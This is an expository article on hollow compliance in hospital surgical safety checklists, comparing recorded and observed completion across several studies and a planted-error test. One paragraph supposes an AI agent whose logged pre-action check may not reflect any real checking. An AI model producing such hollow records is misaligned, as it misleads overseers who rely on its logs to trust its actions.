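# Hollow compliance and checklist fatigue in hospital safety protocols

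## The surgical checklist and what "completed" can mean

A safety checklist is a list of actions that people go through before or during a task to make sure none has been missed. Hospitals require such lists before many risky steps. The best known is the 19-item Surgical Safety Checklist, which the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced in 2008 for operating room teams. The team goes through the items aloud, and somebody marks the list as complete.

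Checklist marks often do not match what happened. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, reviewed video of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen and found that staff had dealt aloud with 47% of the items at the proper time. The electronic records for the same operations showed 89%. Compliance is hollow when a record or recitation presents a check as complete but the actual checking never took place. One suspected cause is checklist fatigue, a claimed loss of care or willingness as checklists grow longer and more numerous. Measuring either requires a definition of a "completed" check, but hospitals and researchers use the word in at least four ways.

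Aviation made checklists routine before medicine did. *Design approaches for developing quality checklists in healthcare organizations* (Kwong, Cole and colleagues, 2025) traces their wide use to a 1935 accident in which two expert pilots died because nobody had released a lock on the aircraft's controls before take-off. Boeing then wrote checklists for its pilots, and regulators later made them compulsory. In an early medical success, intensive care staff in Michigan used a checklist of infection-control practices between 2003 and 2005 and cut the bloodstream infections that patients get from central lines, the tubes that run into large veins. WHO's surgical checklist followed within a few years.

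### Three pauses in one operation

The WHO implementation manual (2009) describes how a team should run the checklist. The checklist has three phases, each at a point where the team can still correct a mistake fairly easily.

| Phase | Moment | Who takes part | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Before anaesthesia | At least the nurse and anaesthetist, with the patient where possible | Identity, site, procedure and consent; marking of the site; anaesthesia machine and drugs; pulse oximeter (a sensor that reads blood oxygen); allergies; difficult airway or risk of inhaling stomach contents; risk of heavy blood loss |
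| Time-out | Before the first incision | Nurse, anaesthetist and surgeon | Introductions by name and role; patient, procedure and place of incision; antibiotics within the last 60 minutes; the surgeon's expectations; the anaesthetist's concerns; the nurses' concerns, including sterility; essential scans on display |
| Sign-out | Before the patient leaves the operating room | Nurse, anaesthetist and surgeon | Name of the procedure performed; counts of instruments, sponges and needles; specimen labels; equipment problems; key concerns for recovery |

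One person, the checklist coordinator, leads all three phases. This is often a circulating nurse, who does not assist at the operating table. The coordinator puts each question to whoever can answer it. For example, the anaesthetist might answer a question about allergies, and the patient, if awake, might confirm which operation is planned. Before the incision, the coordinator asks everyone to stop, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurse each confirm that they agree on the patient, the procedure and the site. WHO gives the coordinator the power to stop the team from proceeding until it has dealt with every item, but concedes that using this power may irritate colleagues.

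The checklist should be spoken aloud and take no more than a minute per phase. WHO expects it to be far less effective as a purely written instrument, and states that "the goal is not rote recitation". The paper sheet matters less, and a hospital may put the finished copy in the patient's record "if desired".

Different people can read, answer and tick the checklist's items. When a London hospital piloted the version for England and Wales, Vats, Vincent and colleagues (2010), in *Practical challenges of introducing WHO surgical checklist*, proposed that nurses lead the process to flatten the operating room's hierarchy. In Copenhagen, the list appeared only on a computer screen and only the nurses had authority to tick it, but a gynaecologist said the items aloud in 43 of the 45 time-outs that Møller and colleagues watched.

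Møller and colleagues divide checklist items into procedural checks and communication prompts. A procedural check has an answer that somebody can look up or observe, such as who the patient is, which side the surgeon will operate on, or whether there is an allergy. A communication prompt requires people to talk. Examples are introductions and the questions about what the surgeon expects to be difficult and what worries the anaesthetist. The categories sometimes overlap. The Copenhagen team classed the function check of the pulse oximeter as communication, though anyone near the monitor can see whether the oximeter is working. The distinction matters because one careful person can complete a procedural check alone, while a prompt needs other people to take part. Catchpole (2015) points out that operating teams often have no single calm moment in which everyone can take part, and that rank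 and professional pride still affect who speaks, however well designed the list is.

### How the checklist became compulsory

WHO launched the checklist in June 2008. Seven months later it was a requirement in England and Wales, based on a pilot study of nearly 8,000 patients that reported fewer deaths and complications. The National Patient Safety Agency's *WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (2009), an alert to the National Health Service, gave chief executives until 1 February 2010 to make sure that teams completed the list for every surgical patient, including those under local anaesthetic. It also required a registered member of the team to record the checklist's use in the patient's notes. In Canada, Shared Health's *Safe Surgery Checklist* (2024), a poster for staff in Manitoba, gives the same two instructions, to use the list for every operation and to document its completion.

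*Checking in on the Checklist* (Buissonniere, 2019) reports that by 2019 almost 90% of operating rooms in highly developed countries had adopted the surgical checklist, and health ministries in at least 20 countries had made it a national standard. Lifebox, a surgical safety charity, reported pooled studies in which teams used the checklist in 75% of operations across 94 countries between 2014 and 2016. Use was lower in less developed countries and where the main language is not one of WHO's six official languages.

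Making the checklist mandatory gave the written record a purpose that WHO had not designed it for. A ministry can count forms to check compliance, but it cannot hear what a team says before an incision.

### Recorded, performed, attended to, able to matter

Antibiotics protect best against wound infection when the patient receives them within the hour before the incision, so at time-out the coordinator asks aloud whether that has happened, and usually the anaesthetist answers. A hospital that reports this item as completed might mean that somebody ticked the box, or that somebody asked the question and got an answer. It might also mean that people were listening and the anaesthetist thought about the time of the dose before replying, or that if the answer had been no, the patient would have received the drug before the surgeon cut.

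Official statistics mostly record whether a checklist was marked complete. Health Quality Ontario counts a checklist as completed when the coordinator confirms that team members have carried out or addressed every necessary item in all three phases, so the figure depends on one person's report of what the team did. Ontario requires hospitals with operating rooms to publish the result, according to Sault Area Hospital's *Surgical Safety Checklist Compliance* page, which gives the hospital's own recent figure as 97.79%. For the whole province, Health Quality Ontario's *Surgical Safety Checklist* page gives 99.2% for the first half of 2023, and Ontario Health's *Surgical Safety Checklist* page gives 99.5% for the first half of 2025, when few hospitals submitted data. These figures measure recorded completion of whole checklists, but a study can also calculate recorded completion rates for individual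 items.

Finding out which items a team performed requires an observer or a video reviewer. Observed completion is the share of items that this person saw or heard the team do, and it depends on the scoring rules. Møller and colleagues credited an item only if at least one staff member spoke about it during the right phase. This rule measures whether staff mentioned an item, not whether they did the task it refers to. The local checklist in Copenhagen placed the antibiotic item in the sign-in, and teams mentioned it in 5 of 45 sign-ins. The researchers could not tell from this how many patients had received antibiotics, and left the question to future studies.

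Attention has to be measured separately, as engagement, which is the share of people present who stop other work and attend during the check. The Copenhagen reviewers counted people as unfocused if they were opening instruments, pulling on gloves, using a phone or chatting. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013), a study of 294 operations in Britain, graded each time-out on whether the team communicated all the information, whether everyone was present and whether they took an active part. Turley and Brindle (2026), in *Mining the Gap*, describe a newer tool, CheckPOINT, with which observers rate adherence, communication, attitude and engagement on separate seven-point scales. All these methods record outward signs, so they can miss a person who stands still and faces the coordinator while thinking about something else.

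A hospital that measures only adherence to a surgical checklist can miss how often items are not completed purposefully. Periop Leader, a publication for operating-room managers, summarised a study of 591 operations that scored both adherence to the pre-incision items and their "purposeful completion". Adherence was about 96% whether or not the operation was later delayed. Purposeful completion was lower, at 77.1% in the delayed operations and 80.5% in the others. The difference between the groups is small, and a study of this kind cannot show that careless checking caused the delays.

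Whether a check could have changed what happened next is the hardest thing to observe, because most checks find nothing wrong even when they are done properly. When a team confirms that it has the right patient, for example, an observer cannot easily tell whether it would have stopped for the wrong one. A check is worth something only if the team is more likely to stop or change course when there is a fault than when there is none. Some hospitals and researchers look for evidence of this in the errors that teams catch. *Meaningful use and good catches* (Putnam, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) proposes such catches as a more appropriate measure of a checklist's effectiveness. Southern Health's *Surgical Safety Checklist Observational Audit and Analysis*, a Canadian audit form, includes a question on whether the checklist averted an error or omission, but its compliance percentage seems to cover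 only the nine questions before the ones on team discussion and averted errors. Catches are also hard to interpret, because a month without one may mean that everybody prepared well or that nobody was listening. Researchers can get round this with a planted-error test, in which they put a known error into a check and see whether anyone objects.

### When compliance is hollow

The four meanings of "completed" can be ordered as recorded, performed, attended to, and able to matter. As a working definition, compliance is hollow when a check succeeds in an earlier sense but fails in a later one. Someone may tick the box without asking the question, ask it when nobody is listening, or ask it when everyone is listening but no answer could change the plan. The last case is hollow even though the team paid attention, because the check can't do its job. For example, a question about antibiotics comes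 too late after the incision, and it is also ineffective if the coordinator asking it is someone no surgeon would allow to halt the case.

Staff themselves describe the first two forms. Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014) interviewed 51 Canadian nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*. Several said that colleagues marked the review as complete when it was not. One surgeon said that if a team had done some part of the list, "then it's considered complete". Another spoke of people "just going through the motions".

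Hollow compliance differs from falsification in that its definition does not depend on motive. A nurse who ticks a box for a check she knows nobody did has falsified the record, and the compliance is also hollow. The surgeon with the relaxed idea of "complete" may not have lied, but the result for the patient is the same. A record can also be falsified when compliance is not hollow. If a team counts the sponges, finds one missing and records that none are missing, the check worked but somebody lied about the result.

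An honest omission is a different failure, in which the team forgets the sign-out or runs out of time and leaves the boxes blank. The patient loses a safeguard, possibly an important one, but anyone who reads the record can see that the step was missed and respond.

Some departures from the checklist are justified. WHO allows a team to go ahead without a working pulse oximeter when life or limb is at stake, if its members agree on the need to proceed. It also lets a team skip the patient's own confirmation in an emergency, as long as everyone understands why. These deviations become hollow only if someone afterwards ticks "yes" as though the check had been done as usual.

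### Harder cases

An anaesthetist may glance at the oximeter, see a good reading and say nothing, and the nurse then ticks the box. Møller and colleagues met this situation. They report that staff had completed the oximeter and anaesthesia machine checks but mentioned each one aloud in only one of the 45 operations, so each was recorded as not completed in the other 44. By the definition used here, a silent check like this is not hollow, since somebody did look and the look could have led to action. It is still weaker than the protocol calls for, because nobody else has the chance to disagree. *Does Our Checklist Meet the Goals*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), has hospitals confirm that staff will read every item aloud, without relying on memory, so that the whole team can hear. A tick against a communication prompt is hollow if nobody speaks, because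 a surgeon who privately reviews the difficult steps has informed no one.

A nurse may tick the oximeter box without looking at the oximeter or asking about it, assuming that the anaesthetist has checked it. If the oximeter happens to be working, the entry is true but still hollow, because the nurse would have ticked the box even if the sensor had been lying on the floor.

Items that do not apply are easier to judge. WHO's form has a separate "not applicable" box for site marking, antibiotics and imaging. For antibiotics, WHO wants the team to confirm aloud that the drug is not appropriate before anyone ticks that box. A team that does so has carried out the check, but a "not applicable" ticked out of habit is as hollow as a habitual "yes". The National Patient Safety Agency's form merges the two answers into a single "yes/not applicable", so a reader of the record cannot tell a marked site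 from an operation that needed no mark.

Whether an item verified an hour ago still counts as completed depends on whether the fact can change and who needed to hear it. An allergy will still be there, but a sponge count can go out of date in minutes. Teams in Copenhagen counted instruments and sponges and confirmed the count aloud in every operation, but often did so more than ten minutes before the final closure of the wound. Møller and colleagues gave credit for a count at sign-out in only 42% of the sign-outs that took place. They were right to be strict, since the purpose is to know what is inside the patient when the wound closes. Some repetition is deliberate even when the facts don't change. WHO has the team discuss expected blood loss twice so that the anaesthetist and nurses get a second safety check. The patient's identity is confirmed at both sign-in and time-out, and gynaecologists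 took part in just two of the 45 Copenhagen sign-ins. Somebody who ticks the time-out item because identity was confirmed at sign-in has therefore recorded an agreement that the surgeon may never have given.

A nurse might tick the whole column in advance to save time, then conscientiously do each check. Her compliance is real once she has finished, but the record would look the same if a phone call had interrupted her halfway, and the ticked boxes can no longer remind her where she stopped. *Compliance with Surgical Safety Checklist completion in the operating room*, a study at the University of Gondar Hospital in Ethiopia, describes a local rule that the coordinator could tick a box only if somebody had answered the question. If staff follow such a rule, a tick is at least evidence of an answer.

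An item-by-item audit misses a checklist recited to a distracted room. The coordinator reads every item correctly and at the right time, and someone mutters "yes" to each while the others open packs and talk. Recorded and observed completion are both 100%. Some procedural checks may still be valid, if the person answering actually looked at the wristband or the consent form. But the introductions and the discussion of risks are ineffective, as is the agreement on patient and site, for which the manual calls for everyone in the room to stop. Yoong, Reilly and colleagues (2025) worried that the checklist had become this kind of "tickbox" exercise, so in *How We Really WHO* they set out to observe the team's engagement as well as the completeness of the time-out.

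Similar doubts arise over some software. An AI agent is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, that can also use tools to run commands, send messages or change records. A company may use required pre-action reasoning, which means the agent must write out a check or a justification before it takes a consequential action. For example, it may have to confirm that it has the right customer's account before it deletes anything. The written check is kept in a log, much as a tick is kept in a patient's notes, and a reader of the log still has to find out whether the agent checked anything and whether a different answer would have stopped the deletion.

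## Items recorded as done that were not done

Several groups of researchers have filmed operations or observed them in person, then compared what they saw with the hospital's records. Most found that staff had recorded far more checks than they had done. The gap varies greatly between hospitals, partly because researchers count checks in different ways.

### Two filmed operating rooms

The most recent comparison comes from Belgium. *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) covers 212 endovascular procedures, in which surgeons treat blood vessels from the inside with wires and thin tubes. All were performed between May 2021 and December 2022 in one hospital's hybrid operating room, which has built-in imaging equipment. A system called the OR Black Box recorded video and sound. Two raters scored each time-out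 item from the recordings, and the researchers compared these scores with the checklists the teams had filled in at the time.

On average, the teams recorded 95.5% of the time-out items as complete, but the raters saw them complete 46.8%. The median number of completed items was 15 on the form and seven on the video. Observed completion was significantly lower than recorded completion for nearly every item except the patient's name.

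Nobody started a time-out in about one procedure in eight, but this explains little of the gap. Even if the average counts every skipped time-out as zero, the teams that did hold one covered only about 53% of the items. The use of paper lists doesn't explain the gap either. Teams used a paper list in 70 procedures and an electronic one in 142, and Turley and Brindle note that the raters saw fewer items completed with the electronic version.

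Møller and colleagues had a smaller sample in Copenhagen but published results for every item. They filmed 47 consecutive operations in a single operating room between August and October 2021. They excluded one because the audio failed and another because the patient withdrew consent. Of the remaining 45, all but one were planned. The local checklist has 28 items, with 15 at sign-in, eight at time-out and five at sign-out. For each item in each operation, the researchers noted whether it was done on the video and whether it was marked as done in the electronic record.

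Their overall figures, 89% recorded and 47% observed, cover all three phases. For time-out alone, the phase the Belgian researchers studied, the figures were 95% and 47%, almost exactly the Belgian result.

The overall percentages suggest about 25 ticks and 13 spoken items per operation on the 28-item list. The published counts for individual items add up to slightly fewer, about 24 ticks and 12 spoken items, apparently because the overall percentages give each phase equal weight even though the sign-in is three times as long as the sign-out. By either calculation, an average operation had about twelve more ticks than spoken items. The record was at least 98% complete in half of the 45 operations, but no team spoke more than 72% of the items at the proper time.

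### The Copenhagen list, item by item

The table lists selected items, with the number of operations (out of 45) in which the nurse ticked each one and the number in which somebody said it aloud during the right phase.

| Phase | Item | Ticked | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Patient's identity | 39 | 45 |
| Sign-in | Allergies | 40 | 37 |
| Sign-in | Risk of heavy blood loss | 31 | 2 |
| Sign-in | Essential images on display | 31 | 1 |
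| Sign-in | Surgical site marked | 29 | 0 |
| Time-out | Patient's identity | 45 | 45 |
| Time-out | Procedure | 45 | 45 |
| Time-out | Surgical site | 45 | 34 |
| Time-out | Critical events the surgeon expects | 41 | 31 |
| Time-out | Critical events the anaesthetist expects | 40 | 10 |
| Time-out | Introductions | 43 | 3 |
| Time-out | Position of the patient | 43 | 0 |
| Sign-out | Name of the procedure performed | 42 | 34 |
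| Sign-out | Concerns for recovery | 41 | 23 |
| Sign-out | Equipment problems | 40 | 3 |

Staff always confirmed who the patient was and, before the incision, which operation was planned. They usually mentioned allergies. They mostly left out the discussion of what might go wrong, along with introductions and the state of the equipment. The surgeon's expectations came up three times as often as the anaesthetist's, though the record had almost the same number of ticks for both.

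The first row shows the opposite error. In at least six operations, the team confirmed the patient's identity aloud at sign-in but nobody ticked the box. These missing ticks do not harm patients, but they suggest that some of the mismatch between the records and practice is clerical error.

The sign-in records fell into two groups. In 14 operations, the nurse ticked fewer than 65% of the sign-in items, and five items, including blood loss, antibiotics and the anaesthesia machine check, were never ticked. In the other 31 operations, 12 of the 15 items were ticked every time. Nothing in the videos suggests that these teams were that thorough, since no team spoke more than 60% of the sign-in items. It looks as though nurses either left the anaesthetic items blank or ticked them all together.

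The half-empty records were probably more accurate. They averaged between six and seven ticks out of 15, close to the six sign-in items that the average team in the study said aloud. An auditor who had only the forms would have counted those 14 operations as the hospital's failures.

The records showed a sign-out, the checklist phase at the end of the operation, for 42 of the 45 patients (93%), but teams held one in only 36 operations (80%). At least six patients therefore have a record of a whole phase that never took place. The researchers used a fairly generous time window, counting any sign-out held between ten minutes before wound closure and the patient's departure from the room.

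### Comparisons made without cameras

Researchers found similar gaps before operating rooms had such video systems. Giles, Munn and colleagues (2017), in *Use of surgical safety checklists in Australian operating theatres*, placed trained observers in 11 hospitals and audited medical records. The records showed 86% of the checklist as complete, but the observers saw teams complete 27%. Teams confirmed the patient in 99% of the operations and the procedure in 97%. They addressed allergies in 80% and the instrument count in 56%. Teams must have skipped most of the remaining items most of the time for the average to be as low as 27%.

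The widest gap on record, also from Australia, appears in *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* (Brown, Bermingham and colleagues, 2021). Before the researchers began a campaign to improve compliance at their own institution, patients' notes showed 100% compliance, but direct observation showed 3.5%. The campaign later raised the observed figure to 63%.

*Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist*, a study of 294 operations in five British hospitals, compared its observations with administrative audits that put checklist use at about 95%. Observers saw teams attempt a time-out in 257 operations (87%), and in 141 of those the team communicated all the required information, which is 55% of the time-outs and 48% of all the operations. Teams attempted a sign-out in only 26 operations (9%). An audit that records only whether a team used the checklist can be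 fairly accurate about the time-out without showing that teams rarely attempt the sign-out.

The official measure in England is still similar to that kind of audit. NICE, which sets quality standards for the health service, defines completion in *Quality statement 6* as the share of operations in which staff complete the checklist. It suggests that hospitals take the data from what staff record locally, such as in electronic patient records.

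Two American studies had similar findings, although neither gives a simple pair of percentages to compare. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) reports 854 observations from ten hospitals. More than 90% of the Colorado hospitals that answered a survey had said they used the checklist. Before the incision, teams verified the patient and the procedure in 95% to 99% of cases, but they introduced themselves in only 30%, heard the anaesthetist's concerns in 39%, and discussed expected blood loss in 19% and the likely length of the operation in 16%. They covered the items due before anaesthesia for fewer than half of patients.

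*Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) found poor adherence to individual items at a specialist children's hospital. According to Biffl and colleagues, staff documented the pre-incision phase as complete in 100% of cases, but teams either skipped most of the items or did not address them as the checklist intended.

Observers occasionally see how a record comes to differ from what was done. *Changes in safety climate and teamwork in the operating room* describes operating rooms where staff mostly dealt with the sign-in after the time-out, when the patient was already under anaesthesia. A nurse assistant usually handed the form to a nurse anaesthetist, who filled it in without involving anyone else. The completed form would have looked like the record of a conversation held while the patient was awake.

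### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

Observers have to decide what counts as doing an item, and a strict rule widens the gap between recorded and observed completion. Under the Copenhagen rule, teams lost marks for two equipment checks done silently and for sponge counts done early. They also got no credit for the patient's position, which staff tended to mention before anaesthesia although the list has it at time-out.

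If every team had received credit for both silent equipment checks, the early sponge count and the patient's position, the average would have risen from 12 items to between 15 and 16. This would still be more than eight short of the 24 items recorded as done.

Some of those eight might also have a harmless explanation. Staff sometimes dealt with sign-in items out of the cameras' view, before the patient reached the operating room. A person can also see without asking whether the surgical site is marked or the scans are on display.

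That defence doesn't work for five of the communication prompts on the Copenhagen list: the introductions, the surgeon's expectations, the anaesthetist's expectations, the name of the procedure performed and the concerns for recovery. Across the 45 operations, the record had 207 ticks for these items, but the video showed someone saying them in the right phase only 101 times. At least 106 ticks therefore had no matching conversation at the point where the checklist calls for one. Some of those conversations may have taken place earlier in the day, but these ticks are still the clearest cases of hollow compliance in any of the studies.

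The most alarming figures come from a different rule, which counts the whole checklist as failed if one item is omitted. Under this rule, a team that does most things properly will nearly always fail. For example, if teams complete each item on a 19-item list 84% of the time, and omissions are independent of one another, only about 3.6% of operations will have a perfect checklist. The 3.5% that Brown and colleagues observed is so low that it probably comes from a rule of this kind. If so, it does not mean that staff ignored 96.5% of the items. It also isn't directly comparable with the 100% in the notes, if that figure came only from finding a completed form.

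A reported completion rate can depend heavily on whether partial checks count. In *Adherence to the Pediatric Preinduction Checklist Is Improved When Parents Are Engaged*, observers watched 484 checks before anaesthesia for children's operations and listened for six items that a parent could confirm, such as the child's weight and allergies. Teams said all six in 41% of cases and only some of them in 55%. A hospital could truthfully report that 41% of the checks were complete or that 96% were at least partly done.

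Other studies have used rules that fit neither pattern. *Is the Surgical Safety Checklist successfully conducted?* (2013), a Geneva study, counted an item as checked only if one team member confirmed it and another validated the answer. *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist* (Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues, 2018) used independent observers in an Austrian hospital, who followed all three phases of the checklist and graded compliance on a four-point scale. Because the rules differ, ranking hospitals or countries by such figures would be a mistake. The Belgian and Copenhagen results are more useful than most because each compares the same items in the same operations.

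Some surgeons object to counting items at all. Watters (2017), in *The World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, an editorial in the same journal issue as the study of 11 Australian hospitals, argues that the checklist was not designed as an audit of its separate components. Watters considers it a misconception that each item needs its own tick, and blames this misconception for some of the apparent failures. Watters prefers a large wall chart that the whole team can read, but does not excuse poor compliance. This is a fair argument against treating a low observed score as proof of bad care, but a much weaker response to the gap between what was recorded and what was done. A hospital that thinks separate ticks are pointless can stop collecting them, but if the form has a tick beside "introductions", it is reasonable to ask whether anyone introduced themselves.

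### Observers, cameras and who pays for them

People often behave better when they know somebody is watching, an effect called the Hawthorne effect. In these studies it should make the gap between recorded and completed items look smaller than it is, because a team that knows it is being observed completes more items than usual. The researchers tried to limit the effect. In Colorado, the observers were operating room staff who had no part in the case and took notes without the team's knowledge. In Copenhagen, the cameras had been running for nearly a year before the study began, though everyone in the room knew about them and had consented.

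Several people can watch the same moment on video more than once. The two Belgian raters agreed well with each other and moderately well with their own earlier scores when they rated the same material again. In Copenhagen, three researchers scored the first five operations independently and settled their differences by discussion. Pairs of them scored the next 30, and one researcher scored the last ten alone. It is fairly easy to judge whether somebody said "allergies" before the anaesthetic took effect, so rater error is unlikely to explain a gap of twelve items.

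The commercial interest in this evidence deserves more suspicion. Surgical Safety Technologies sells the OR Black Box and presents it on its website as a way to improve checklist compliance. Evidence that paper and electronic records are unreliable helps the company sell it. The Belgian percentages come from a summary that the company published, and the Copenhagen researchers rated their videos at the company's premises in Toronto. In a commentary on the Belgian study in the same journal, Turley and Brindle confirm the sample and the gap but do not repeat the percentages. Turley also helped develop CheckPOINT, the rating scale that the Belgian raters used and that the two praise in their commentary.

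None of this shows that anyone distorted the results, and observers who were not selling cameras found gaps at least as large. In the 11 Australian hospitals, the gap between 86% and 27% was wider than the gap in either filmed operating room.

The Belgian, Danish and children's hospital studies, like Brown and colleagues' audit, each describe a single institution, and hospitals differ so much that one is a poor guide to the rest. The data from those 11 hospitals help with this weakness too. In the five British hospitals, teams attempted a time-out in 42% to 100% of operations, depending on the hospital, and communicated everything in 15% to 83% of time-outs. In Colorado, three hospitals completed the checks before anaesthesia in 5% of cases or fewer, while two others reviewed at least some of those items in more than 90%.

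The largest set of observations comes from *Remote Assessment of Real-World Surgical Safety Checklist Performance* (Riley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2024), which analysed OR Black Box data from 7,243 operations at seven North American academic centres. There is no written record to compare with these observations, but they suggest that the low scores on video are not limited to two European operating rooms. Teams held a time-out in 98.4% of the operations and a debrief, the equivalent of a sign-out, in 62.3%. During the time-out, teams that introduced themselves completed 31.3% of the prompts and the others 18.7%, which works out to an average of roughly 24%.

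### Hospitals where teams did nearly everything

Some observers have found much better compliance. *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist* (Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues, 2019) reports on 72 time-outs that two trained observers from outside the operating room staff watched at the University Hospital of Basel between April and August 2017. Teams completed each item in 96% to 100% of cases, except for the surgeon's opening call for the time-out, which another member of the team often made instead. They read the whole list, as the protocol requires, in 87% of the observations, which is a good result for a measure that allows no omissions.

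The table compares some of the Basel figures with those from Colorado and Copenhagen. The items on blood loss and imaging are part of the sign-in in Copenhagen, but part of the time-out in Basel and Colorado.

| Item | Copenhagen | Colorado | Basel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity | 100% | 95–99% | 100% |
| Procedure | 100% | 95–99% | 99% |
| Introductions | 7% | 30% | 99% |
| Anaesthetist's concerns | 22% | 39% | 99% |
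| Expected blood loss | 4% | 19% | 99% |
| Essential imaging | 2% | 36% | 97% |

The three hospital systems are indistinguishable on the first two rows, confirming the patient and confirming the operation, but differ widely on the rest. Teams in all three seem to have made those two checks a habit.

The Basel figures may make the hospital look somewhat better than it was. The observers chose operations that were convenient to attend, and in 21% of the situations they watched, team members openly acknowledged their presence. Even so, teams carried out only seven of the 32 observed sign-outs (22%) correctly, so being watched was not enough to produce a good sign-out. In most of the other 25, the surgeon or the nurses had already left the room or the anaesthetist was busy elsewhere.

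Another contrary result comes from China. *Attitudes and compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist* combined a staff survey with observation at five sites and found that teams completed 87% of the 17 items on the health ministry's version of the list. One hospital reached 100% on 21 of the 22 items the researchers looked for. *Prospective Investigation of the Operating Room Time-Out Process*, a single-hospital study, also found high compliance before the incision. Teams there stopped ten time-outs because of a safety concern, which is some evidence that the checks could change what happened next.

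The design of the list probably accounts for part of the spread. Basel cut the checklist to two phases and assigned nearly every time-out item to the anaesthetist, the surgeon or the nurse. In Copenhagen, a gynaecologist usually spoke the time-out without a paper list. Surgeons working that way may well have remembered the patient and the procedure but forgotten the sterile field, which was ticked 40 times at time-out but never mentioned aloud.

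The Chinese observations support the idea that teams are more likely to discuss an item if it is on the form. The ministry had dropped five of WHO's items from its version, and teams discussed those five in 54% of cases, compared with 87% for the items it had kept. Teams also covered the surgeon's items better in the three hospitals where anaesthetists led the checklist than in those where nurses did. With only five sites, though, that difference could come from something else about the hospitals.

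The effect of surgical specialty is less clear. In the British study, specialty made no difference to how often teams attempted a time-out or sign-out. In the Colorado study, specialties differed significantly on most individual items, and general surgeons did worse than orthopaedic surgeons and neurosurgeons on introductions, blood loss and several other items. The two findings are compatible, since a team can hold every time-out and still skip items. Biffl and colleagues suspected that general surgeons were skipping items that seemed irrelevant to a routine hernia repair, or introductions among people who already knew each other. They could not test this because the observers had not recorded how complex each operation was.

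## Checks carried out without attention

A team can read out every item on the checklist without noticing that an answer is wrong. Paediatric surgeons in Mainz, Germany, deliberately gave wrong answers to find out how often this happens.

### One false statement in each of 120 time-outs

*The timeout procedure in pediatric surgery* (Muensterer, Kreutz and colleagues, 2020) describes a 16-month planted-error test in a department that performed 1,800 operations over that period. The surgeon opens the time-out and reads the child's details from the consent form. In each of 120 randomly selected operations, the surgeon deliberately made one false statement. The researchers planted errors in fewer than one operation in ten to avoid making colleagues suspicious. The parents had consented, but among the staff only the research team, the chief of anaesthesia and the director of operative services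 knew about the study.

A random list determined the kind of error, and the surgeon made up the details. A false name had to sound plausible. A false operation had to involve the same part of the body as the real one, so the surgeon might say they were moving an undescended testicle when they were repairing a groin hernia. A false age could be off by up to 50%, so a ten-year-old's age might be given as anything from five to 15. A medical student or a stand-in noted whether anybody objected before the doctors' part of the time-out ended. If nobody did, the surgeon corrected the error, for example by claiming to have just remembered that the mother had mentioned an allergy.

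The researchers had expected teams to catch more than 90% of the errors. The teams challenged 65 of the 120 errors (54%), even though they went through every element of the time-out in all 120 operations.

| False statement | Planted | Challenged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 30 | 23 | 77% |
| Name | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| Site or side | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| Allergy | 14 | 7 | 50% |
| Operation | 16 | 7 | 44% |
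| Age | 30 | 9 | 30% |

Teams challenged 33 of the 60 errors in name, side, allergy or operation (55%), any of which could lead to the wrong treatment. Wrong ages therefore do not explain the low total, although they are often harmless and some were probably too close to the truth to seem worth correcting. The rates for those four kinds of error are imprecise because there were so few of each. For a wrong operation, the true rate could plausibly be between 20% and 70%. The difference between the rates for sex and age is much more certain. Muensterer and colleagues suggest that people were attentive enough to react to an obvious discrepancy but not to a subtle one.

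The time-outs had some value because an objection was a reliable sign of an error. In the 120 operations, nobody objected to a correct detail.

Anaesthetists made about 42 of the challenges (64%), nurses 18 (28%), surgeons in training four (6%) and medical students one (1%). Anaesthetists use a child's age, weight and allergies in their own work, and they speak during the time-out. Nurses speak too, but their turn comes after the point at which the surgeon corrected the error, so they had less chance to object. Rank probably played a part as well.

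The paper describes the other 55 errors as having gone "unnoticed", but the study can't show that, because the student recorded only what people said and nobody asked the staff afterwards why they had kept quiet. Some may not have been listening, and others may have listened without knowing the right answer. Some may have heard the mistake and taken it for a slip of the tongue, or known that the surgeon was wrong and not dared to say so. Silence for any of these reasons would leave a surgeon's real mistake unchallenged. The researchers could have distinguished some of these cases by asking each person privately what they had just heard.

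The 54% figure could be too high or too low for ordinary practice. The researchers led these time-outs themselves and left nothing out, whereas most teams skip items. But they ended the test before the nurses' items and the surgeon's closing question about whether everyone agreed. The errors also came from the most senior person in the room, reading from a document, and a team might be more willing to correct someone else's mistake.

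### How many people stop and listen

Cameras can at least show who stops working during a check. In the 7,243 North American operations that Riley and colleagues analysed, an average of 75.5% of the staff in the room paused and took part in the time-out, and 54.6% did so at the debrief. Engagement in Copenhagen was about the same at the time-out (77%), but higher at the sign-out (66%) than at the North American debrief. Typically, six people were present at a Copenhagen time-out and five of them were paying attention.

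If one person in six is distracted, the effect depends on who it is. In Mainz, a time-out without the anaesthetist's attention would have lacked the person who caught most of the problems. Neither set of averages shows which team members were busy.

Yoong and colleagues found that a team can complete most of a checklist while some of its members are not paying attention. They watched 70 obstetric and gynaecological operations, in which staff properly asked and answered an average of 92% of the 19 time-out items. An audit of spoken items would have put this hospital far ahead of Copenhagen. But in 92.8% of the operations, at least two team members were not engaged and were doing something non-essential. The observers also noted distracting sounds in 61% of cases, visual distractions in 26%, irrelevant chatter in 22.5% and people coming and going in 13%.

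Yoong and colleagues also rated how likely a team member was to be able to speak up. The average rating was 8.78 out of 10, whoever led the time-out. This is only partly reassuring, because the ratings did not involve a real error, and the Mainz surgeons were also confident in their team until they tested it.

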